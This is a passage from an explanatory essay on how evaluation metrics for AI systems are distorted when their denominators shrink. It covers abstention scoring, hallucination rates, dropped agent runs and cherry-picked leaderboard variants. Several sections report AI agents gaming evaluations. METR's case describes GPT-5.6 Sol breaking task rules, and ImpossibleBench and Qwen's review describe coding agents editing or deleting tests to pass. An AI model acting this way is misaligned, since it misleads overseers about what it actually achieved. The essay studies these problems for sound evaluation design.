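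In a chat window, however, users also see the refusals. Near-silent's users would get no answer to 99 out of 100 questions, and most would stop asking.

Users may also see guesses that the ratio leaves out. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests expert knowledge with 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its instructions to the grading model include a response that admits to not knowing who devised a famous thought experiment, then suggests two philosophers, one of them correct. Because of that admission, the response counts as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's rule it would probably count as incorrect, since it resembles the hedged answer about van Dijk. Under *AA-Omniscience*'s more lenient rule, a model could put a disclaimer in front of every doubtful guess. Readers would still see the guesses, but the wrong ones would no longer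 count in the denominator.

It is most plausible that abstaining does little harm when a person or another tool can find the answer. An agent with a search tool can look up an answer if its model abstains instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but few false answers, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit this kind of work because they help send queries to the right tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* suggests that a model that hedges more might be more useful in journalism than one that always produces an answer. A reporter can research a question the model leaves unanswered, but may print a wrong answer if it is stated confidently.

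Even so, the amount of work abstention leaves depends on who or what answers the skipped questions. If a researcher needs six minutes for each one, Careful leaves 40 hours of work and Near-silent leaves 99, compared with 100 hours with no system at all. Jackson and colleagues describe tools as also demanding time and resources, and say that a model with little knowledge can search badly because it misreads context and acronyms. A model that abstains often may therefore also be poor at the lookup meant to make up for its abstentions.

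Accuracy on answered questions excludes every question on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstains, so it treats needless abstentions the same as wise ones.

**The answered questions resemble the ones users need.** If the test questions come from the same population as users' questions, and the system abstains in the same way in both settings, its answers to users will be right about as often as its answers on the test. A company that tests a support bot on a random sample of last month's customer queries comes close to meeting these conditions.

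Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, half of them routine and half needing a specialist. A system called Careful answers 480 of the routine questions and gets 432 right (90%). It answers 120 of the specialist questions and gets 78 right (65%). Its overall accuracy on answered questions is 510 out of 600, or 85%. A user with only specialist questions would get an answer 24% of the time, and about one in three of those answers would be wrong.

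Abstention varies with the kind of question. On RevisitQA's unanswerable questions, Zhong and colleagues found that the median model abstained 62.3% of the time when the images were of poor quality, but only 26.6% of the time when the camera had never shown the thing in question. A test with many blurred frames would make these models look good at abstaining when they should, though their users might mostly ask about things that happened off camera. A prompt that discourages abstention would also change which questions the models answer. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model they class as reliable may not remain so on questions of a different difficulty.

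The defence therefore supports a narrower claim, that accuracy on answered questions indicates how far to believe an answer when a user's questions resemble the test's. The measure has a further weakness as a basis for choosing between systems, because each system's denominator contains a different set of questions. Full may well have correctly answered the ten questions that Near-silent answered, along with 590 others. A fairer comparison of accuracy would use only the questions that both systems answered and report how many there were.

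### Composite scores that credit abstention

One way to deal with changing denominators is to use a score that covers all the questions. SimpleQA's F-score does this by combining accuracy on all questions with accuracy on answered questions. Other composite scores give points for abstaining, so a system that rarely answers can do well on them.

Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, tests a method that puts a multiple-choice question to a model in several languages, translates the answers back, and picks the one that agrees best with the rest. If the agreement falls below a cutoff, the system withholds the answer. Duwal can still check the withheld answer, so each question has one of four outcomes: the system gives a right answer, gives a wrong one, withholds a right one or withholds a wrong one. He considers accuracy on answered questions unsuitable for comparing cutoffs because each cutoff changes the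 denominator. His composite uses a constant one:

composite = (right answers given + wrong answers withheld) / all questions.

Duwal himself points out that a bad model could score a perfect 1 by answering one question correctly and abstaining on all the others. On a test of 200 questions, this happens if the model gives one right answer and withholds 199 wrong ones, because withheld mistakes count as successes. Abstaining can therefore raise a worse model's score more. A model that would be wrong 90% of the time scores 0.90 if it never answers, while one that would be right 60% of the time scores 0.60 if it answers everything.

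Duwal corrects this by multiplying the composite by coverage and calls the result effective accuracy. The model with one answer now gets 1 × 1/200 = 0.005. But the correction has a side effect, which appears when comparing three policies for a model that knows 60% of the answers and always withholds wrong answers first.

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Composite | Coverage | Effective accuracy |
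|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Withhold half of the wrong answers | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Withhold every wrong answer | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A system that abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong scores no higher than one that answers everything, and the highest score goes to a system that abstains on only half of those questions. Duwal acknowledges that the formula is biased towards answering, but keeps it because he introduced it only to deal with poor models.

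The formula also matters for Duwal's results, because he compares effective accuracy with the method against plain accuracy without it. A model can raise its effective accuracy by abstaining, even if it finds no new right answers. If its plain accuracy is a, it can reach at most ((1 + a)/2)² this way. For Swahili, where the best plain accuracy was 28.5%, the limit is about 41%. Duwal reports 34.2%, so abstention alone could account for the whole gain. For Bengali, where the best plain accuracy was 24.5%, the limit is about 39%. He reports 42.0%, so the method probably did find more right answers, although 200 questions per language leave a wide margin of error.

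RevisitQA's main score is harder to game. Zhong and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the percentage of answerable questions that a model gets right and the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. A system that always abstains or never abstains scores 0.

A model that abstains heavily can still rank first. In one subset of 309 questions about simulated rooms, only 49 were unanswerable. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking came first with 48.8 out of 100. It abstained on all 49, but also on 51.2% of the answerable questions. It gave about 133 correct responses, counting the justified abstentions. Qwen3.5-9B gave about 151 correct responses but scored 0 because it abstained on none of the 49. A user might still prefer GLM's behaviour if false answers are harmful, but the composite score doesn't show how many useful answers GLM withheld.

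InternVL3.5-8B's composite score was 14.6 when it watched the videos and rose to 21.5 when it saw only the answer options, without the video or question. The higher score came with more frequent abstention. Both scores are below the 26.8 that random abstention can reach, so neither reflects much skill.

### Hallucination rates

A hallucination, in this context, is a false answer that a model presents as fact. Jackson and colleagues wanted to measure how often a model gives one when it doesn't know the right answer. Their test has a fourth grade, for answers that are nearly right but too vague or too detailed. They define

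hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator is every question that the model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, current in October 2026, uses the same definition.

An advantage of this design is that a developer cannot lower the rate by adding easy questions, because questions the model answers correctly change neither the numerator nor the denominator. The rate is meant to measure whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly, separately from how many questions it can answer.

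The drawback is that a model can now shrink the denominator by answering correctly. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 1/1, or 100%. If it had declined that one question, its rate would be 0%. A model that answers 50 questions incorrectly and declines the other 50 has a rate of 50%, which looks better than the first model's 100%. If a model answers every question correctly, its rate is 0/0, which is undefined.

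In the earlier example, Full's rate is 400/400, or 100%. Any system would get 100% if it attempted every question, got at least one wrong and gave no partly right answers. Careful's rate is 90/490, or 18%. Near-silent gets 0/990 and Silent gets 0/1,000, so both have the best possible rate, 0%. Accuracy on answered questions at least gives Silent no score, because Silent answers no questions.

Learning more can also make the rate worse. Suppose Careful learns the answers to 300 of the 400 questions it used to skip. It now has 810 right answers, the same 90 wrong answers and 100 abstentions, so its hallucination rate rises from 18% (90/490) to 47% (90/190).

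On the latest leaderboard, the most accurate model has a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it gets about 22% wrong. Dividing that by the 32% it doesn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reports, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy is no higher than about 49%. Fable therefore answers at least 19 more questions in every hundred correctly than Argon, despite its much higher hallucination rate.

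Argon's advantage is still partly real, because it gets at most 4% of all questions wrong, against Fable's 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a system can have a low rate without abstaining on almost every question. Its rate of 11% and leading net score of 54 imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

The hallucination rate was more misleading in the 2025 results. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Haiku's 26% applies to the 84% of questions it did not get right, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. The same calculation gives about 49% for GPT-5. Leaving partly right answers aside, about 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with about 44% of GPT-5's. An answer from either model was therefore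 about equally likely to be right, although GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times as high.

Before the v1.1 update, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. A rate of 1% means that of every 100 questions the model did not get right, it answered one wrongly and declined the others or got them partly right. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on this test generally rises with model size, so MiniCPM5-1B probably knew few of the answers and declined most of the questions.

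## Success rates when attempts are left out

An evaluator can shrink the denominator of an agent's success rate by leaving out attempts, much as a model shrinks its own denominator by abstaining from questions. If an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and the evaluator drops 30 of the failures, the published rate is 50/70, or 71.4%, instead of 50%.

The change depends on how many attempts the evaluator drops and how many of those had succeeded. If p is the success rate over all attempts, d the share of attempts dropped and q the success rate among the dropped attempts, then

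published rate = (p − d × q) / (1 − d).

In the example, p = 0.5, d = 0.3 and q = 0. If 10 of the 30 dropped attempts had succeeded, the published rate would be 40/70, or 57.1%. If 15 of them had succeeded, q would equal p and the rate would still be 50%. Dropping attempts therefore does not change the rate if the dropped attempts succeeded as often as the rest, although the smaller sample leaves more uncertainty.

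A reader can put limits on the success rate over all attempts only if the evaluator says how many attempts are missing. If 50 of 70 published attempts succeeded and 30 are missing, that rate must lie between 50/100, if all the missing attempts failed, and 80/100, if they all succeeded.

### Which exclusions distort the rate

Excluding runs is usually harmless if the evaluator fixed the exclusion rule before seeing the results and a run's outcome doesn't affect whether the rule excludes it.

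| | Outcome has little effect on exclusion | Outcome affects exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed before the results | Drop every run that a power cut interrupts | Drop every run that uses up its memory |
| Rule chosen after the results | Drop all runs from a machine that turns out to be faulty | Read through the failures and drop the ones that seem unfair |

An evaluator who chooses the rule for excluding attempts afterwards can try several and keep the one that gives the highest success rate. Fixing the rule beforehand prevents this, but excluding attempts that run out of memory still raises the rate if those attempts are mostly on tasks the agent cannot do. Even excluding attempts interrupted by power cuts can raise it, because a power cut is more likely to interrupt an eight-hour attempt than a ten-minute one, and the longer attempts may be on harder tasks.

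Evaluators can also apply a neutral exclusion rule unevenly. Suppose 50 of the 100 runs succeed, and a network fault affects five of the successes and five of the failures. Dropping all 10 affected runs leaves 45/90, which is still 50%. But people tend to investigate failures, and an evaluator who looks for the fault only in failed runs will drop five of them and publish 50/95, or 52.6%.

Clinical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a trial. Suppose they assign 100 patients to a drug, 30 stop taking it because of side effects, and 50 of the other 70 recover. The recovery rate among those who stayed is 71.4%, but this leaves out the patients who could not tolerate the drug. The usual main analysis, called intention-to-treat, counts all patients in their assigned group, including those who drop out. If none of the 30 recovered, the rate is 50%. Random assignment makes the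 treatment groups comparable at the start, but removing dropouts can undo this because people who quit one drug may differ from people who quit another.

In AI evaluation, giving every system the same tasks plays a similar role. If one agent crashes on the 30 hardest tasks and the evaluator drops those runs, that agent is scored on an easier test than its rivals. Counting every attempt is often simpler here than in medicine. Trial researchers may not know what happened to a patient who left, so they have to fill in the missing outcome, whereas a crashed agent has usually not done the task. An evaluator can also repeat a run that failed because of a power cut, which trial researchers cannot do with a patient.

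### What evaluation software does with failed runs

Many exclusions come from software settings. Inspect is an AI evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains which outcomes enter the denominator, using an example with four test items. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and the grader, a second model that marks the answers, returns an unreadable verdict on the fourth. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it excludes the third and fourth items.

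Whether a failed item stays in the denominator should depend on whose output failed. If the tested model does not follow the required answer format, its answer counts as incorrect and stays in. If the grader's output is unreadable, the item has no score and is excluded.

| What happens | Inspect's usual treatment | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the wrong format | Incorrect | Yes |
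| Empty answer | Scored as zero | Yes |
| Refusal | Scored on whatever the model produced | Yes |
| Time or token limit reached | Scored, nearly always as incorrect | Yes |
| Program error during a run | Evaluation stops, or the run goes unscored if the evaluator tolerates errors | No |
| Unreadable verdict from the grader | Unscored | No |

(A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of one, and a token limit caps how much text a model can read and write.)

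By default, the whole evaluation stops at the first program error. That is inconvenient with hundreds of long agent runs, so AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a setting that tolerates errors in, for example, up to 10% of runs. Those runs get no score. If 10% of runs are left out and all of them would have failed, a true success rate of 50% is reported as 50/90, or 55.6%. Another setting scores these runs on what the agent did before the error. In the four-item example, if the third item had hit an error while the model was working and its partial result were scored as incorrect, accuracy would be 1/3 instead of 1/2.

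Refusals can also be excluded from the denominator. Inspect has an option that turns refusals into errors. If an evaluator uses it while tolerating errors, the model gets credit for abstaining, much as it does when accuracy is measured only on answered questions.

Retrying crashed runs can inflate the success rate as much as dropping them does. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success, a 30% chance of ordinary failure and a 30% chance of crashing because of a bug in the agent. With one retry after a crash, the success rate rises to 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 52%. With unlimited retries it approaches 0.40/0.70, or 57.1%, the same rate the evaluator would get by dropping the crashes. AISI warns that inputs that trigger such a bug get extra attempts, and advises checking whether results on retried items differ significantly from the rest.

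Some exclusions are hard to find even in the counts that Inspect reports. Evaluators often run each item several times and average the scores. If an evaluator runs an item twice, and one run is correct while the other has no score, the default average is 1.0 and the item counts as scored. The summary then shows no unscored items, although the missing score is still visible in the individual run records. Other tools allow similar gaps. LangChain, which makes software for building and testing AI applications, documents an option that keeps errored runs out of the log so that the evaluator can find and rerun them later. If the evaluator doesn't rerun them, the log contains only the runs that finished without an error.

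Timeouts are different because the limit is part of the test. AISI describes them as an early exit from a run, not an error, and Inspect scores whatever exists at that point. The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same principle on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix reported problems in real software. An agent that exceeds the token limit must submit its current code at the end of that turn. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the evaluator then runs the tests on that code as usual, so an unfinished run stays in the denominator and can still pass.

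If timeouts count as failures and the limit is too tight, the score partly measures the limit. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, raising the token limit meaningfully increased the estimates of how difficult a task models could handle, so the estimates from lower limits were probably too low. Dropping the timed-out runs would not correct this, because it would remove the tasks that need the most tokens. It is better to raise the limit or publish it with the score.

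### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published three estimates of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates differed only in how they treated one kind of run. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon does not measure how long the model runs.

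METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR detected rule-breaking by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

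| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the runs gave an estimate about six times as high, with an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out runs usually has a smaller effect on a plain success rate. Here, discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so METR had to extrapolate the curve far beyond the remaining evidence.

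Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and breaks the rules in every run on 16-hour tasks. If those runs count as failures, the success rate falls from 80% at four hours to 0% at 16, so the 50% point lies between those lengths. If they count as successes, the rate rises to 100%, and the data contain no 50% point. If the evaluator discards them, the evaluator has no data on tasks longer than four hours and must extrapolate the 50% point from how steeply success fell up to that length.

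METR's standard method counts the runs as failures, so METR did not choose the lowest figure after comparing the three. This method also keeps every attempt in the denominator, as an intention-to-treat analysis would. But a run in which the model broke the rules doesn't show whether it could have finished the task within them. Counting the run as a failure is right for measuring how often the model completes tasks as instructed, but 11.3 hours may be too low as an estimate of the most the model can do, which is often the concern in safety testing.

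Discarding the rule-breaking runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as it did on the others, which is doubtful if models break rules mainly when a task is hard. Counting the runs as successes gives full credit for work that the model did not do as required. All three estimates also depend on how well METR detected rule-breaking, because any such run it missed presumably counted as a success.

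METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also considers 270 hours to be well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

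The choice of treatment could also have changed GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking. Transformer describes the model's 11.3-hour figure as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 71 hours, it would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6.

### Tasks missing from SWE-bench Verified

Evaluators can leave out whole tasks before any run begins. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later fixed the remaining tasks and used all 500. Epoch's own evaluations use 484.

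A reader can calculate how much such an exclusion could matter without knowing anything about the missing tasks. If a model scores s on 477 tasks, it has solved 477 × s of them. On the 23 others it could have solved none or all. Its score on all 500 must therefore lie between

0.954 × s and 0.954 × s + 4.6 percentage points.

For a score of 75%, the limits for each version of the test are as follows.

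| Tasks used | Tasks left out | Lowest possible score on 500 | Highest possible score on 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | 23 | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| 484 | 16 | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| 489 | 11 | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| 500 | 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% |

A high score can fall further than it can rise, because the model has already succeeded on most of the tasks counted. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks might be better or worse than one that scores 74% on all 500. A fair comparison would use only the 477 tasks that both models attempted, but this requires results for each task.

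Epoch left out 16 tasks because they did not run reliably on its systems. Some had tests that needed internet access, which Epoch blocks to prevent cheating, and others needed incompatible software versions. Both problems came from the test setup rather than any particular model's answers. Including a task whose tests cannot run would lower every model's score without measuring anything about the models.

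Excluding broken tasks could still bias a score if they are harder or easier than average, so Epoch estimated the effect. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on a public leaderboard where all 500 tasks ran, and would have scored 59.8% with Epoch's 16 excluded tasks removed. These figures imply that it solved about 10 of the 16, close to its overall rate. In the worst case, a model that solved all 484 remaining tasks and none of the 16 would have a score 3.2 points too high. Epoch expects a far smaller effect because 11 of the 16 were each solved in at least one run on that leaderboard, though not necessarily the same run. This evidence suggests that Epoch's exclusions have little effect on scores, but it doesn't cover the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out.

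These differences are now mainly of historical interest, because the best models are close to the benchmark's ceiling and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping. The models OpenAI tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's experts examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

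Deleting those 82 tasks would have created a new exclusion problem. OpenAI looked for flaws only where o3 struggled, so the audit could not find tasks that o3 passed consistently because their tests were too lenient. For a hypothetical model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks but none of the flawed 82, deleting them would raise the score from 80% to 95.7% (400/418). Much of this rise might be fair, because a model should not lose points to a faulty test. But an audit of failures alone can only remove tasks that lower the score. The evaluator who looked for network faults only in failed runs introduced the same bias. OpenAI instead recommended a different benchmark.

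### Deleted and skipped tests

The share of automated tests that a program passes is another ratio metric. If 40 of 50 tests pass, the pass rate is 80%. A coding agent that deletes the 10 failing tests raises the rate to 40/40, or 100%, without fixing anything. Marking those tests to be skipped has the same effect if the report leaves skipped tests out of the total. If the agent deletes every test, the rate is 0/0, and the reported result depends on the convention for an empty denominator.

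*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents pass tests by breaking instructions. It altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task and told agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 54% of the time on versions of SWE-bench tasks where two tests contradicted each other, and 76% of the time on versions where one test had a wrong expected result.

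Those figures include methods other than changing the tests. For Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, changing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the passes on the contradictory version. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of those tasks, so it probably changed the tests in around two tasks out of five. These changes include both edits and deletions. The tasks had no honest way to pass, so agents probably change tests less often in ordinary work.

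Two later measurements found much lower rates. The Qwen Team at Alibaba reviewed runs from the training of one of its models, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports tampering with tests or their expected results in 3.69% of them. The runs with tampering solved the task 47.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. This correlation does not show whether tampering was ineffective, perhaps because the team had already closed some loopholes, or whether the model tried it mostly on tasks it was failing.

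*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on a total of 504 steps of programming work and found no added skip markers and no case in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. If the steps were independent, zero cases in 504 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The agents edited test files in 445 steps, but the task required new tests, so an edited test file is weak evidence of tampering.

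Deleting a test can also be ordinary maintenance, for example when a developer removes the feature it checks, so the number of deletions does not measure how often gaming occurs. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of pull requests in which people working without agents modified and deleted existing tests more often than people working with agents.

The effect on a score depends on whose copy of the tests the evaluator runs. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) is a set of 199 programming tasks on one piece of software. It counts a task as passed if every test passes in the version that the agent leaves behind, including tests that the agent wrote. Agents can change which tests have to pass within each task, although they cannot reduce the number of tasks, which is the denominator of the headline score.

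The best agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7, passed 64.8% of the tasks and broke existing tests in 16%. In the remaining 19% or so, it apparently failed only because some of its own new tests failed. Leaving those tests out would have turned the failures into passes, so the rule penalizes an agent for testing its own work thoroughly. Taken literally, the rule would also pass a system that did nothing, as long as the existing tests passed. Because they know the rule is open to abuse, Yan and Kjolstad audit the results for empty tests, weakened tests and patches without substantive changes, and advise reading the pass rates alongside that audit.

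SWE-bench Verified avoids this problem by grading with the original project's tests, so deleting the tests an agent sees doesn't remove any from the evaluator's copy. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of that performance. It also reduced cheating, especially by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by changing tests, but other ways of cheating still worked.

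Zhong and colleagues also gave agents the option to stop and flag a faulty task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Flagging is a form of abstention, so evaluators have to decide whether flagged tasks stay in the denominator. Dropping them would give agents a reason to flag tasks that are merely difficult.

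### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can keep every attempt in each evaluation and still leave out entire evaluations. Suppose a developer tests ten identical copies of an agent, each with a true success rate of 50%, on 100 independent tasks per copy. Their scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best score will average about 57.7%. If the developer publishes only that score, the denominator is 100, although the developer ran 1,000 attempts and about 500 succeeded. Publishing only the best score excludes evaluations based entirely on their results, even if the developer planned to do so in advance.

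Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, let certain companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. The score is not a simple success rate, but it has the same weakness when developers hide some of their results.

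Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not calculate how much any company gained.

Researchers tested the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. This rough estimate assumes normally distributed errors and no real differences between variants.

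When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Choosing the better of two versions is a normal part of development, and users benefit if it really is better. The bias comes from choosing a version by its score and then publishing that same score, because the higher score tends to be partly luck. Scoring the chosen version again on new votes would remove that bias and keep any real improvement.

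The size of the advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing with variants of differing quality, but the paper gives two results that are hard to reconcile. In one place, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. However, the basic argument does not depend on either simulation, since the highest of several noisy scores is higher on average than a single score.

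Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would show readers how many attempts a company had made. A limit alone would only reduce the advantage. With three identical variants and the same margin of error, the best score would still be about 9 points too high on average.

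## What to score when the denominator is zero

System C flagged none of the 1,000 software changes, so its precision is 0/0, which is undefined because every number x satisfies 0 × x = 0. For the results table, an evaluator can record zero, record one, or leave the value undefined and skip it in any average. The evaluator can also pool the counts by adding them up over all classes or tasks and dividing once, so that an empty denominator in one class doesn't make the overall score undefined.

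The right choice depends partly on whether there was anything to find.

| | Something to find | Nothing to find |
|---|---|---|
| System predicts something | Precision and recall both defined | Precision 0, recall 0/0 |
| System predicts nothing | Precision 0/0, recall 0 | Precision 0/0, recall 0/0 |

A system that makes no predictions fails completely in the first column and is entirely correct in the second. Its precision is 0/0 in both, so a convention that uses only the system's predictions must give both cases the same score.

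### Software defaults and macro averages

Many published scores follow whatever convention the evaluator's software applies. When a system makes no positive predictions, the Python library scikit-learn sets precision to zero by default and prints a warning. According to scikit-learn's *precision_recall_fscore_support*, users can choose one or "not a number" instead, and the library leaves "not a number" values out of averages. The R package yardstick, from tidymodels, returns a missing value with a warning. When it averages over several classes, it removes missing values, also with a warning.

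Scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.metrics.precision_score* has an example with six items, two from each of three classes, and a classifier that assigns all six to the first class. Precision is 33% for the first class and 0/0 for the other two. The macro average, the mean over the classes, is 11% if the undefined values count as zero, 33% if the software skips them, and 78% if they count as one.

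A system can exploit this by no longer predicting its weakest class. Suppose a classifier has 90% precision on its first class (720 of 800 predictions correct), 60% on its second (90 of 150) and 20% on its third (10 of 50). It then stops predicting the third class and leaves those 50 items unlabelled. In the last column, it also stops predicting the second class.

| Convention | All three classes | Without the third | First class only |
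|---|---|---|---|
| Macro average, record zero | 56.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Macro average, skip | 56.7% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Macro average, record one | 56.7% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Pooled average | 82.0% | 85.3% | 90.0% |

If undefined values count as one, dropping a class raises the average unless its precision was already 100%. With skipping, dropping a class pays whenever its precision is below the mean of the others. Pooling has a similar threshold, but a class with few predictions moves the score less. Only recording zero never rewards the system for dropping a class. (If the classifier had to label every item, the 50 items would move to the other two classes and probably lower their precision.)

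Recording zero can be unfair, however, when a class is missing from the test set. If 10 of 50 classes happen not to occur in a sample, a perfect classifier never predicts them, and its macro precision is 80%. Its precision on those ten classes would be defined only if it predicted them by mistake, and it would then be zero anyway. The evaluator can avoid this by averaging only over classes that occur in the test set. This also skips classes, but which ones are skipped depends only on the test set, so a system can't remove a class from the average by never predicting it.

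### F1 for a silent system

F1 often needs no convention at all. Its usual formula, 2PR/(P + R), has no value if precision P is undefined, but substituting the counts for P and R and cancelling one factor of TP gives

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

If a system flags nothing, TP and FP are zero and FN is the number of positives in the test set. System C therefore scores 0/(0 + 0 + 100) = 0. System B, with one correct flag, scores 2/101, or 2%, and System A scores 168/220, or 76%.

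The cancelling step is valid only when TP is above zero, so using the second formula for a system that predicts nothing is a choice. The choice is easy to defend, because a system that finds none of the 100 faults should get no credit. According to scikit-learn's documentation, F1 under that formula is undefined only if TP, FP and FN are all zero, meaning there was nothing to find and the system predicted nothing. That case is rare over a whole test set but common when evaluators score each day, image or document separately.

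### Push notifications at TREC

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared tasks, ran into this case in 2015. Systems watched a live sample of Twitter for ten days and could send a user up to ten tweets a day on each topic. Lin, Efron and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC-2015 Microblog Track*, describe the scoring. A system's score for one topic on one day was

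(sum of the gains of the tweets sent) / (number of tweets sent).

A highly relevant tweet had a gain of 1, a relevant one 0.5 and any other 0. Tweets that repeated information also had a gain of 0, and the gain shrank with delay, reaching zero after 100 minutes. A system that sent nothing had a score of 0/0, so the organisers made its score depend on whether any relevant tweets existed.

| | System sends nothing | System sends something |
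|---|---|---|
| Relevant tweets that day | 0 | Usual ratio |
| No relevant tweets that day | 1 | 0 |

An empty run, which never sends anything, scored 0.2471 over the 51 topics that the judges assessed. This implies that 126 of the 510 combinations of topic and day had no relevant tweets. Forty of those came from four topics that had no relevant tweets on any day. The organisers kept these topics to see whether systems would recognise them.

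Of the 37 runs that research groups submitted, 13 scored higher than the empty run, one scored the same and 23 scored lower. The best run, which had human help during the test, scored 0.3175. In a second task, where systems compiled a daily email digest, the same rule gave an empty run the same score, and only three of 42 runs beat it.

Lin and colleagues were unsure whether their rule was right. Notifications interrupt the user, so a system should get credit for not sending pointless ones. But on a day without relevant tweets, a system scores one if it sends nothing and zero if it sends even a single tweet, and such jumps make it hard to tune a system.

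Tan, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems*, compared the official rule with one that gives every system zero on "silent days" (days without relevant tweets), whatever it sends. They found "no discernible relationship" between the runs' scores under the two rules, even though the tweets were the same and only the value for silent days changed.

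Tan and colleagues saw a case for each rule. The official rule rewards a system for sending nothing when there is nothing to send, which matters to a user who follows many topics. But a user who receives nothing cannot know whether there was anything to receive, so a silent day has no value to her. Without studies of real users, they could not say which rule better matched people's preferences.

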